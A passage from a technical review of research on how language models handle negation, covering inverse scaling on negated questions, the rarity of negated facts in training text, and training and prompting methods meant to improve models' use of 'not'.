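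All three of these predictions are too far from 50%. One likely reason is that the formula allows a model only to repeat its original answer or switch to the other one. If adding "not" sometimes makes the model pick a letter more or less at random, its score will move towards 50%, whichever side it started on. The scores with solved examples fit this explanation. They are closer to the predictions for all three models, presumably because the examples make the task clearer. With these examples, text-davinci-001 scored 9%, close to the 12% that a model would score if it answered 88% of the original questions correctly and always ignored "not". The examples therefore seem to have taught it the format of the questions without making it use the negation.

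Another problem is that $t_2$ measures whether a model can tell two sentences apart when given both, which is a different skill from using "not" to choose an answer. Judging by its scores on the original and negated questions, text-davinci-003 behaved as if it switched its answer only about 73% of the time, whereas its $t_2$ implies 98%. The figures for text-davinci-002 are 57% and 90%. That model's score also rose from 56% to 88% when the prompt explained that a negation means choosing the wrong answer to the original question. It could evidently recall the facts and detect the negation, but did not reliably combine the two without help. However, the prompt supplied the method, so the 88% does not show that the model could interpret the negated questions by itself.

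The measurement of $t_2$ is also flawed. Every pair of sentences seems to have been a statement and its negation, with only the order of the options "the same" and "different" varying. A model that always chose "different" would therefore score 100% without processing the sentences. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 mostly chose "the same" and scored 22%, which makes its $s_2$ equal to −0.56. A probability cannot be negative, so the prediction for that model has no clear meaning. Setting $s_2$ to zero instead gives a prediction of 0.39, close to the observed 0.36.

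### Negated cloze questions

Inverse scaling is not limited to questions with two options. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong and colleagues gave models 3,360 negated cloze questions based on ConceptNet, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". Each comes with a list of words that would make the sentence false, here "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". They measured how much of the probability of a model's top predictions fell on these words:

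$$H = \frac{\sum_{w \in T \cap W} p(w)}{\sum_{w \in T} p(w)}$$

Here $H$ is the weighted hit rate (lower is better), $T$ is the set of the model's most probable words, $W$ is the question's list of wrong words, and $p(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$. The sum in the numerator covers only words in both sets. Suppose a model's top five words are "drug" (20%), "food" (10%), "medicine" (10%), "vitamin" (5%) and "toy" (5%). "Drug" and "medicine" are on the list of wrong words and account for 30 of the 50 percentage points, so $H$ is 0.6.

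Truong and colleagues first tested four models from the research group EleutherAI, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest error rate, and the rate rose with size but stayed below 0.15. The 6-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 0.083. OpenAI's much larger models did worse, with 0.172 for the one the researchers call GPT-3 and 0.195 for its instruction-tuned successor. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

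The measure is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that has never learned what ibuprofen is will rarely predict "painkiller", with or without "isn't", so it will have a low error. A model that completed every sentence with "the" would have a perfect score. Separating sensitivity to negation from knowledge would require knowing how often each model predicted the listed words without the negation. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of wrong words is a weakness, because a model can avoid them all and still produce an irrelevant word.

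They also put the affirmative sentence first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___". This greatly increased the error. The error rose further when they replaced "expectorant" in both sentences with a meaningless placeholder, even though the placeholder had no association with medicine. The models were apparently copying a word from the previous sentence, much as BERT did in the mispriming experiment.

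Both this study and the larger NeQA include OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which Truong and colleagues call GPT-3, and its successor, text-davinci-003. Between these two models, accuracy on NeQA rose from 31% to 71%, but the error on cloze questions also rose slightly. So whether a model seems to have improved at negation can depend on the form of the question. A multiple-choice question is clearly a test in which the model only has to choose between two letters, whereas an unfinished sentence can be followed by almost any word and doesn't indicate that anyone wants a true answer.

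### Asking for the wrong answer

The negation can also be in the instruction rather than the question. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, changed requests such as "Give me a possible correct answer to the question" to ask for an "incorrect" answer. They used 300 items from each of nine existing tests. Some, such as TriviaQA, ask for facts, while others ask for the most sensible ending to a story.

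On all nine tests, larger versions of GPT-3 did better with the original instructions and worse with the negated ones, while the average of the two scores stayed at about 50%. As with Ettinger's 18 pairs, a model that ignores the negation would produce this pattern, because every gain on the original items is an equal loss on the negated ones. The falling scores on the negated items therefore add no information about negation beyond what the rising scores provide.

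Instruction-tuned models also got worse with size on the negated instructions. Training smaller models on negated instructions improved their performance on those but worsened it on the original ones, and the average stayed at about 50%. These models had apparently learned to choose wrong answers regardless of whether the instruction contained "correct" or "incorrect". Three 13-year-olds who answered items from three of the nine tests scored an average of 31.3 percentage points higher than the best method.

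These results cast some doubt on one explanation for the NeQA results. Zhang and colleagues suspected that negative prefixes cause no clear inverse scaling because they replace a word instead of adding one. But Jang and colleagues found clear inverse scaling using "incorrect", "unnatural" and "inappropriate", which all have negative prefixes. The position of the negation may matter more than its form. Asking for a wrong answer is also unusual, and a model trained only to continue text might treat "incorrect" as a mistake in the prompt.

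### Why a later study found gains with size

In contrast to earlier evidence, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* that larger models generally handled negation better. They gave nine instruction-tuned models a passage to accept as true, followed by a statement, and asked whether the statement was true or false. Each statement came in two versions that differed only in whether the main verb was negated, so exactly one version was true. One English set has 2,600 pairs based on Wikipedia facts, and the other has 6,261 based on descriptions of everyday photographs. They negated the statements with a program, then checked them all by hand.

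Their measure of sensitivity is the percentage of pairs on which a model gave opposite verdicts, which is an answer change rate. These are the results for the English sets:

| Model | Parameters | Wikipedia facts | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 73.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 64.8% | 62.4% |
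| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 89.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Mistral | 12 billion | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral | 22 billion | 91.5% | 66.8% |
| Mistral | 123 billion | 91.3% | 80.6% |

The Llama and Qwen models improved with every increase in size, with most of the improvement on the Wikipedia facts coming between the smallest and middle versions. The Mistral models were less consistent. Their sensitivity on the photograph descriptions fell from 87.1% to 66.8% between the 12-billion and 22-billion models, and the largest version recovered only part of the loss. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between size and sensitivity is 0.82 for the English Wikipedia facts but only 0.27 for the photographs. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia passages state the needed information more explicitly, whereas the photograph descriptions rely more on common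 sense. They found a similar contrast overall in Czech, German and Ukrainian translations.

They say their findings contradict those of Truong and colleagues, and suggest that the choice of models and the amount of fine-tuning could explain the difference. This is plausible, since none of their nine models was trained only to predict text. The scores of OpenAI's models in the NeQA experiments also varied more with version than with size. Increasing GPT-3 from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters barely changed its score, while moving from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003 added 40 percentage points.

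The scoring method matters at least as much. NeQA counts correct answers to negated questions, so its score depends on both knowledge and sensitivity to negation, whereas an answer change rate measures how often a model's answer changes between a question and its negated version. Suppose a small model knows 60% of the original answers and switches its answer for 10% of negated questions, while a large one knows 90% and switches for 30%. The large model is three times as sensitive to negation, but the formula from *Beyond Positive Scaling* gives it 34% accuracy on the negated questions, compared with 42% for the small model. The same two models would show inverse scaling on NeQA and improvement with size on the measure Vrabcová and colleagues used.

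The tasks also differ in where the facts come from. In the 2025 study, as in the tests about Jessica, the text contains the relevant information, so accepting a negated statement need not conflict with anything the model learned in training. The beagle question instead requires a model to reject the word that its training makes most probable.

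## Rare negation in training text as a proposed cause, 2020 to 2025

Kassner and Schütze and Zhang and colleagues both suspected that models ignore "not" because negation is rare in their training text. This is a natural explanation, since a model can learn what "not" does only from text that contains it. But it could mean several different things:

- Negation words, such as "not" and "never", are rare.
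- Negated facts are rare. People might use "not" constantly when they write about plans, quarrels and feelings, but seldom to say what a robin isn't.
- The exact negated fact in the test is missing. A model might have read millions of negated facts without ever reading "A robin is not a tree".

The remedy depends on what the training text lacks. If negation words are rare, more negated text of any kind should help. If negated facts are rare, the added text would have to be factual. If every fact has to appear in its negated form, adding text can't solve the problem, because there are too many false statements to write out the negation of each one.

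### How often people write negations

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, counted how many of about 11 million English sentences contained a negation. They used a program trained on stories in which people had marked the negations.

| Kind of text | Sentences | With a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations | 510,458 | 29.92% |
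| Film reviews | 616,287 | 28.97% |
| Books | 1,809,184 | 28.45% |
| Spoken conversations | 538,973 | 27.43% |
| Book reviews | 4,845,154 | 22.64% |
| OntoNotes, a mixture of news and other text | 63,918 | 17.14% |
| Wikipedia | 2,735,930 | 8.69% |

These figures include negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "impossible" and "careless", so "not" itself is somewhat less common than the table suggests. Negation words are still clearly not rare. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and more than one Wikipedia sentence in twelve contains a negation, which would be almost nine million in 100 million sentences. Kassner and Schütze's more careful claim that negated sentences are much less frequent than affirmative ones is still correct, since affirmative sentences outnumber negated ones by about ten to one in Wikipedia and five to two in books.

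A later study by Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found negations in 15.8% to 20.2% of questions. It also examined how often negations matter in the question sets used to train and test models, counting a negation as important if removing it would change the correct answer. In QNLI, a set based on questions about Wikipedia articles, 97.7% of the negations checked were unimportant. For example, one question asks who the broadcaster BSkyB teamed up with "as it was not part of consortium". Another asks when Lavoisier published his work on combustion, and the "no" in the accompanying passage has nothing to do with the date.

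A model can therefore do well on QNLI even if negation has almost no effect on its answers. When Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa on this set, it scored 0.92 out of 1 on questions with unimportant negations and 0.67 on those with important ones. The second figure is imprecise, since only about 20 of the 852 questions they checked had an important negation. BERT was insensitive to "not" in Ettinger's sentences without any training on question sets, so unimportant negations in such sets can't be the original cause.

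### Why people seldom write what is obviously not so

As the brain-response studies suggested, people normally deny something only when somebody might have supposed it was true. Photo captions are a simple example. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) reports that fewer than 1% of the captions in Flickr30K, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with five captions each, contained a negation. For 86% of the photographs with at least one negated caption, only one of the five people describing the scene had used a negation.

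Builders of knowledge bases also have to decide what is worth recording. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of the field, gives "Angela Merkel has no children" as a negative statement that may be worth storing, but points out that storing all true negative statements would make no sense. There are too many of them. Denying every wrong answer to the 34,039 T-REx questions in LAMA, each with about 21,000 candidate words, would take around 700 million sentences that few people would want to read.

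*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method of generating negative statements by treating every statement missing from a knowledge base as false. About 93% of the resulting statements were correct, but people found fewer than 7% of them noteworthy. A typical example of a true but pointless statement is that Stephen Hawking's capital is not Paris.

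Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *UnCommonSense*, looked for more informative negative statements by comparing similar things. For example, lions and zebras have tails, so it is informative that gorillas don't. Their method produced over six million negative statements about 8,000 everyday concepts. They generated these because existing collections contained few useful ones. Less than 2% of the statements in ConceptNet are negative, and some of those are uninformative, such as the statement that an envelope is not alive.

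The ConceptNet figure is weak evidence about ordinary text, because knowledge bases are designed to store positive statements. In Quasimodo, a knowledge base compiled automatically from the web, about 10% of the statements are negative. Many of these are uninformative, such as the statement that elephants cannot quit smoking. But the difference between ConceptNet's 2% and Quasimodo's 10% suggests that the scarcity of negated facts depends a good deal on the source.

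Razniewski and colleagues summarise direct evidence from an analysis of newspapers, blogs and encyclopedias. In newspapers and blogs, negated sentences were mostly about things people had not done or said. Encyclopedias contained few negations, and many of those described a temporary state, as in "Hawking was not initially successful academically". None of these sources contained short negated facts of the kind Kassner and Schütze tested. The survey supports the claim that negated facts are rare, but it gives no frequencies to show how rare.

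People do write negated facts when the opposite seems likely. Razniewski and colleagues mention search queries such as "Why didn't Stephen Hawking win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" as a good source of such facts. This fits BERT's success on the negated sentences in Ettinger's test that someone might naturally say.

The exact test sentence is probably missing from the training text in most cases, but its absence can't fully explain the errors. People know that "A robin is not a tree" is true, even though few have read that sentence. A model may respond to an unfamiliar sentence by matching it to similar ones, as Kassner and Schütze suspected BERT did. The most similar sentence to "A robin is not a ___" is probably "A robin is a ___", which suggests the wrong word. If so, the missing sentence causes an error only because the model has no general rule for "not". The shortage of negated facts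 might explain why it never learned one.

### Answering "no" and writing the opposite

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, found that models often wrote false statements about things they could judge correctly. The researchers used each of 4,000 items from ConceptNet, half true and half false, in two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" In the second, it received the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and had to write a short factual sentence. A correct response was "Lions don't live in the ocean", but models often wrote that lions do.

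The table shows accuracy on the false items after ten solved examples, in per cent.

| Model | Answering yes or no | Writing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 81.6 | 55.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.7 | 61.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 78.4 |

A program scored the sentences by checking whether they contained a negation, and its scores matched human judgments in 95 of 100 cases. The original GPT-3 wrote a negation for 79.8% of the false items but also for most of the true ones, so its higher score doesn't show better judgment.

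Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to training text in which statements are mostly affirmative, while "yes" and "no" answers are more evenly balanced. In one of three experiments relevant to this explanation, they kept five affirmative examples in the prompt and increased the negated examples from 5 to 15. Text-davinci-002 then wrote more correct negations without getting worse on the true items. But examples can also change a model's output by indicating what kind of sentence the user wants, so this result is weak evidence about training.

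In another experiment, the model wrote a sentence from the question instead of from keywords, and its accuracy rose almost to the level of its yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues think this is because written text contains many negated sentences that follow a question, such as "No, lions do not live in the ocean." With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 began about 85% of its sentences with "yes" or "no". This suggests that a model produces negated facts more easily in the kinds of context where people write negations.

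They also counted how often the two keywords occurred together in Wikipedia and another collection of text. When the words appeared together very often, the three best models did worse on false items and better on true ones. For example, "worm" and "bird" often occur in the same sentence, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. The group with the most frequent word pairs had only 126 false items, but the result agrees with Kassner and Schütze's view that associations between words determine many answers.

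This task provides indirect evidence about insensitivity to negation, because its keywords don't include a "not" that the model could overlook. It measures whether a model adds a negation when the facts require one. The results show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still write an affirmative sentence, apparently by default. This tendency weakened somewhat when text-davinci-002 worked through a short deduction first. Its accuracy on false items rose from 61.4% to 70.7%, though its accuracy on true items fell from 88.9% to 84.3%.

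### Equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences

The most direct way to test the rarity explanation is to change the training text. Kassner and Schütze trained BERT-base from scratch on a small artificial language in which negated sentences were as common as affirmative ones. The language had 20 adjectives, in ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad", and its 200 subjects belonged to ten groups whose members all had the same properties. If a group was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true of every member.

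For 70% of the subjects, the training text included both affirmative and negated sentences. For the rest, it included only one kind, and the model was tested on the other. A model that had read "x is good" but no negated sentences about x had to complete "x is not ___" with "bad" or another adjective that did not apply.

BERT scored 0.9 out of 1 on both affirmative and negated sentences from the training text. To do this it had to respond to "not", because no adjective was correct in both versions of a sentence. On unseen sentences of both kinds it scored only 0.2. Making negation as common as affirmation therefore let BERT memorise negated facts but did not teach it a rule it could apply to new ones.

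The size of the failure is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, accuracy on unseen sentences stayed around 0.5, the score expected from guessing adjectives at random, since half of them apply to any subject. That score would mean that BERT had learned nothing useful for the new sentences. A score of 0.2 is worse than chance and could mean that BERT often repeated an adjective it had learned for the other version of the sentence.

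BERT scored equally poorly on unseen affirmative sentences, which also makes the result harder to interpret. If its only problem were with "not", it should have done better on those. It could even have solved much of the test without understanding negation, by noticing which subjects belonged together and copying the group's properties. BERT generalised badly overall in this experiment, perhaps because it trained on only a few thousand different sentences, 2,000 times over. Kassner and Schütze argue that BERT did not overfit, which would mean getting worse at new examples as it memorised old ones, because test accuracy stayed roughly level throughout.

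They then trained the same model to label whole sentences true or false, and it classified every unseen sentence correctly. Because this is a different task, the rise from 0.2 to 1.0 does not show improvement on the original test. The training also gave BERT information it had lacked before, since falsehoods in ordinary training text are not labelled. Here, each false sentence was a true one with "not" added or removed, and it came with the label "false".

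### One negated sentence in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from a small amount of negated text. They took GPT-2 models of several sizes, already trained on web pages, and trained them further on sentences from film reviews, each followed by a verdict such as "This does suggest it is good". A small share of the verdicts used negation instead, so a positive sentence was followed by "This does not suggest it is bad".

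They then tested whether the models could complete both kinds of verdict. On the affirmative ones, larger models always did better. On the negated ones, the effect of size depended on how much negated text the models had seen:

- With 0.01% negated verdicts, larger models did worse, which is inverse scaling.
- With 0.1%, performance first fell and then rose with size.
- With 1%, larger models did better.

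These results are for a single pass through the training text. After three passes, the models trained with 0.01% negated verdicts showed the U shape, and those trained with 0.1% improved steadily with size. Repeating the negated verdicts had a similar effect to adding more. The collection has about 70,000 sentences, so 0.01% is about seven.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the way training works. It reduces the average error over all the text, so errors on rare sentences receive little weight. If $x$ is the share of negated sentences, the average error is

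$$L = (1-x)\,L_{\text{affirmative}} + x\,L_{\text{negated}}$$

Suppose a model ignores "not" and gives the wrong verdict on a negated sentence a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Its error on that sentence is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. Reversing the two probabilities would lower the error by 2.2, to about 0.1. This would lower the average error over all sentences by only 0.0002 if 0.01% of them are negated, compared with 0.02 if 1% are. Training would therefore reduce the error on affirmative sentences first, and on negated ones once little improvement was left elsewhere.

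This experiment can't support the claim that negation words are too rare. A 1% share of negated sentences was enough here, and even Wikipedia has over eight times that share. Rarity can explain the failures of real models only if useful negations are far less common than negations in general, so the explanation again depends on negated facts being rare.

GPT-2 had also been trained on many uses of "not" before the experiment. The extra training may have taught it to ignore a word it could already use to some extent, and a few negated verdicts may have been enough to prevent this. If so, the percentages would not show how much negated text a model needs when trained from scratch.

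### How both results can be correct

Half the sentences in Kassner and Schütze's artificial language were negated, but BERT still failed on new negated sentences. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model succeeded when only 1% of sentences were negated. The models had to learn very different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

A GPT-2 model had the review sentence in its input and only two likely verdicts to choose from, so it could succeed with the rule "if the verdict contains 'not', swap 'good' and 'bad'". BERT had to recall what it had learned about one of 200 subjects and choose among 20 adjectives. It also had to learn which adjectives were opposites, because it had no prior training on English, whereas GPT-2 had already learned a lot about "good" and "bad".

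The variety of the text probably also mattered. In the GPT-2 training text, the verdicts followed tens of thousands of different sentences, too many to memorise easily in one pass. BERT could reduce its training error by memorising a few thousand short sentences, so its training did little to favour learning a rule.

The two experiments suggest that too little negated text can prevent a model from learning a simple rule, but that plenty of it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn one. Neither experiment used real-world facts or tested a model trained on a large body of ordinary text with more negated facts in it. Testing such a model would be the most informative experiment, but much more expensive.

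### Penalising the old answer

Other researchers tried to repair existing models. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT-base further with an objective that directly penalises a wrong word. Their method had three main parts:

1. A program used grammatical rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia. In a check of 100 sentences, 94 of the negations were correct.
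2. BERT received the original sentence followed by the negated one with a word hidden, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___".
3. Training lowered the probability of the word that would contradict the first sentence, here "soul".

The penalty, known as unlikelihood, is

$$L_{UL} = -\log(1 - p(u))$$

where $u$ is the word to avoid. It is close to zero when the word is already improbable and rises steeply as its probability approaches one. To preserve BERT's other abilities, Hosseini and colleagues also trained it to keep its original predictions on affirmative sentences.

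They tested the resulting model on Kassner and Schütze's negated fact probes, without training it on any of them. The error rate is the percentage of negated questions for which the word the model ranked highest was the correct answer to the question without the negation.

| Source | BERT-base | With only the training to preserve predictions | With unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61 | 4.97 | 2.10 |
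| ConceptNet | 2.24 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| T-REx | 21.42 | 21.77 | 11.86 |
| Google-RE | 3.76 | 3.99 | 1.10 |
| Average | 9.01 | 7.98 | 3.95 |

The average error fell from 9% to 4%, while accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. However, 9% was already low because BERT didn't know most of the answers. On T-REx, it answered 29% of the original questions correctly and gave the original question's correct answer to 21% of the negated ones. After the unlikelihood training, it still did so for 12%, so it often failed to avoid an answer that it knew. The middle column also shows that part of the improvement on SQuAD and ConceptNet did not come from penalising words after "not".

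Some of the new predictions look sensible. Before the training, BERT's top prediction for "iOS is not developed by ___" was "Apple", with the same probability as in the affirmative sentence. After the training, "Microsoft" ranked first and "Apple" third. But for "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", the model predicted "vain", "error" and "doubt", which avoid the wrong answer, "Paris", but are not places.

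The method depended on the preceding affirmative sentence. Without it, the average error was 8.1%, only slightly lower than BERT's original rate. Hosseini and colleagues had expected this, because most sentences in Wikipedia don't contain enough information for a model to tell whether their negated versions are false. The larger BERT did not clearly benefit even with the affirmative sentence. The one training setting that reduced its errors also lowered its accuracy on the original questions.

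During training, BERT could have learned simply not to copy a word from the previous sentence when the next one contained "not". The test questions had no previous sentence, so BERT must have learned something more general. But it could still have learned only to avoid its usual answer after "not", which is not enough to choose another word that makes the sentence true.

### Avoiding an answer and understanding a passage

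Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used two training tasks that don't penalise any particular word. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. For example, the answer is yes if "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way". In the other, the model judges whether a second sentence follows the first. "The computer screen stayed blank" could be followed by "It didn't display any images", but not by "It displayed some images". A program created the incorrect second sentences by adding or removing a negation, which it did correctly in 96 of 100 cases.

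They trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million pairs of Wikipedia sentences, then tested them on the negated fact probes and on CondaQA, which has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Each passage has further versions in which people reworded the negation, changed what it applied to or removed it. A model can be right about one version by luck, so the stricter score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version.

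The table shows the effect of the second training task, in per cent. Lower is better for the T-REx errors and higher is better for CondaQA.

| Model | Errors on negated T-REx, before | After | CondaQA, all versions correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22.31 | 2.35 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 24.88 | 5.71 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.36 | 0.31 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 14.32 | 0.38 | 29.6 | 34.0 |

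BERT-base almost stopped giving the old answer to negated T-REx questions, but it hardly improved at answering every version of a CondaQA question correctly. Avoiding the old answer is evidently much easier than working out what a negation implies. Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach an error rate of zero on the negated probes by answering at random whenever the input contained a negation.

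A model could also reach a low error rate by forgetting the facts. RoBERTa-large made errors on 0.78% of the negated T-REx questions after training on both tasks together, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 15.5% to 3.7%. When it was trained on the second task alone, its accuracy stayed at 15.5%, so forgetting doesn't explain the low error rates in the table.

The other three models improved on CondaQA, which is better evidence that they had learned to use negation. But some of the benefit was not specific to negation. RoBERTa-base gained 7.7 percentage points on the original passages and 15.5 points on passages from which people had removed the negation. The training may have improved its general ability to connect sentences and answer questions about them.

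Both repairs gave the models more negated text but also changed the training task, so neither is a clean test of the rarity explanation. If rarity were the only problem, adding negated facts and training the model to predict words as before should be enough.

### Does "not" reveal too little about the next word?

Ettinger had proposed another explanation, that "not" often does little to help predict the next word. If so, a model might gain little from learning about "not" even if negated facts were common in its training text.

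A short calculation shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that a true sentence begins "A robin is not a" and ends with the word $w$. Let $u$ be the word that would make it false, and let $q(w)$ be the probability the model would give $w$ if it ruled out $u$ and kept the other words in proportion. Then $p(w) = (1-p(u))\,q(w)$, and the model's error in predicting $w$ is

$$-\log p(w) = -\log(1-p(u)) - \log q(w)$$

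The first term is the same as Hosseini and colleagues' penalty, so ordinary training on a true negated fact already discourages the false word. The second term is the error from not knowing which of the remaining words comes next, and understanding "not" does not reduce it.

If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.6 after "A robin is not a" and divides the rest equally among 1,000 other words, its total error is about 7.8. Ruling out "bird" would remove only 0.9 of that, because the other 6.9 comes from spreading probability over the 1,000 other words. Learning the affirmative fact reduces the error much more, by 6.4 each time the sentence occurs if the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" rises from 1 in 1,000 to 0.6. If the false word starts at 0.25, as "Toyota" did in BERT's answer about Lexus, ruling it out reduces the error by only 0.3.

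Learning "not" gives a model a small gain on each negated fact in the training text. The two explanations are compatible because the total gain depends on both the number of negated facts and the gain from each, and both seem to be low.

Real text also gives mixed evidence about which words should not follow a negation. A true sentence can begin with words that are false on their own, as in "Birds cannot fly through glass". Training an autoregressive model on this sentence makes "fly" more probable after "Birds cannot". A masked language model also uses the words that come after "fly", so it is less likely to learn the false statement "Birds cannot fly".

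The available experiments do little to show whether models are insensitive to negation because negated facts are rare in training text or because models gain little from each one. In the GPT-2 experiment, the negated verdict had only one correct ending, so "not" was unusually informative and a few examples were enough. Ettinger's natural sentences have a similar advantage, because "isn't very" before one of two opposite adjectives strongly suggests the other, but people are also more likely to write such sentences. In the artificial language, ten adjectives could complete both the affirmative and the negated sentence, and BERT failed on new examples of both. A better test would keep the number of negated facts the same and vary only how many words could correctly complete each one.

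## Negated questions put to instruction-tuned models, 2023 to 2026

A false completion from BERT or GPT-2 can be a reasonable prediction of what someone would write, but this is a weaker justification for a false answer from an instruction-tuned model. Since 2023, researchers have tested such models with true-or-false statements, multiple-choice questions and open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

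### True or false?

In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 short statements from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings. They put pairs of related words, such as "bill" and "bird", into sentence templates. They made mismatched pairs by replacing one word with a randomly chosen one. About two thirds of the sentences contain a negation.

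Each model was asked "Is the following statement True or False?", and the probabilities it gave to the two words as its answer were compared. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of sentence. Vicuna 13B and Flan-T5-xxl are instruction-tuned, while LLaMA 65B was trained only to predict text.

| Example | Correct verdict | LLaMA 65B | Vicuna 13B | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
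| Bills may be part of birds | True | 96.3 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 3.1 | 85.1 | 96.1 |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 1.3 | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 99.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA answered "true" to almost everything. The other two models could tell true from false when there was no negation, but they called nearly every negated sentence false. Flan-T5 did so about equally often whether the words were related (96.1%) or mismatched (93.8%).

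Flan-T5 failed differently from BERT. It reacted strongly to the negation, but it seems to have treated "never" as a sign that the sentence was false, regardless of the sentence's meaning. Testing it only on well-known facts would have hidden the problem, because negating a true statement makes it false. Its results on sentences about opposites support this explanation. It correctly judged only 22% to 26% of true sentences such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context."

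García-Ferrero and colleagues also measured coherence, a strict form of answer change rate. A model is coherent on a pair of words if it gives opposite verdicts on the affirmative and negated sentences, whether or not those verdicts are right. This must hold for every sentence built from the pair, using up to 27 templates. A model that got 95% of its verdicts right, with its errors scattered at random, would judge all 20 sentences in a group correctly only about 36% of the time. Flan-T5 was coherent on 46.4% of the related pairs, which is quite good by this standard, but on only 1.2% of the mismatched pairs.

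The sentences are often odd, as in "Officers are not members of laws in any context". Two native speakers judged a sample of 220 and agreed with the answer key about 90% of the time, but one thought a speaker might say only 20% of the sentences, and the other put the figure at 46%. The researchers considered this an advantage because models are unlikely to have memorised such sentences.

### Training and warnings

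Further training on about 268,500 of these sentences raised Vicuna's accuracy on new ones from 57.8% to 95.7%. To find out what it had learned, García-Ferrero and colleagues repeated the training with only some kinds of sentence. After training on affirmative sentences alone, Vicuna judged 95.7% of new affirmative sentences correctly but only about 6% of negated ones. A model that ignored negation completely would have scored about 4% on the negated sentences, so Vicuna had apparently stopped answering "false" by habit and begun overlooking the negation instead. After training on negated sentences alone, it scored about 96% on negated sentences and 4.5% on affirmative ones.

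Adding some negated sentences to the affirmative training sentences helped, but how much depended on the kind of negation. After training with sentences that negated a whole clause, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", accuracy was only 34.6% on sentences that negated a smaller part, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context". Training with sentences that negated a smaller part worked well for both kinds, and three of the six combinations produced accuracy of about 95% or more on every kind of negation. García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn a general rule for negation, which seems too strong for this experiment. Their better evidence is that Vicuna did not generalise reliably after training on only one relation between words, such as part and whole.

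A simpler approach is to warn the model about negation. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) used the same test and added instructions such as "Pay attention to any negation (words like 'not', 'no', 'never', etc.)." The table shows how that instruction affected three instruction-tuned models, in per cent.

| Model | All sentences, before | After | Negated sentences with mismatched words, before | After |
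|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0, 2 billion parameters | 57.8 | 60.3 | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion | 53.6 | 50.0 | 4.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 66.9 | 66.3 | 19.3 | 30.0 |

The largest gain was 25 percentage points, for Granite on the negated sentences with mismatched words, which brought it to 32.4%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models also lost accuracy on other sentences. Judging by the averages in the original study, the mismatched negated sentences make up about 30% of the test, so a 25-point gain on them should have raised Granite's overall score by about 7.5 points. It rose by 2.5, so accuracy on the other sentences fell by around seven points. The warning probably made the model more willing to call any negated sentence true.

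A different warning, which also mentioned sentences that don't make sense, gave the largest overall improvement, 3.2 points for Granite. Barreto and Jana tested only small and medium-sized open models, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" without letting the models generate explanations.

They also report that, within each model family, accuracy rose with attention to negation words, summed over all attention heads and layers. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only three models per family, and a model with more heads and layers will tend to have a higher total even if each head behaves the same way.

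### "Is it not correct that ...?"

In a true-or-false test, the negation can be in the question instead of the statement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* has 14,320 prompts of this kind on reasoning with words like "probably". Each prompt contains everything the model needs to answer, so the prompts don't test facts about the world. One begins with "Savir must be at the party", and its question is about the conclusion that Savir will probably be there. The question can be "Is it incorrect that ...?" or "Is it not correct that ...?", and the answer key has "no" for both.

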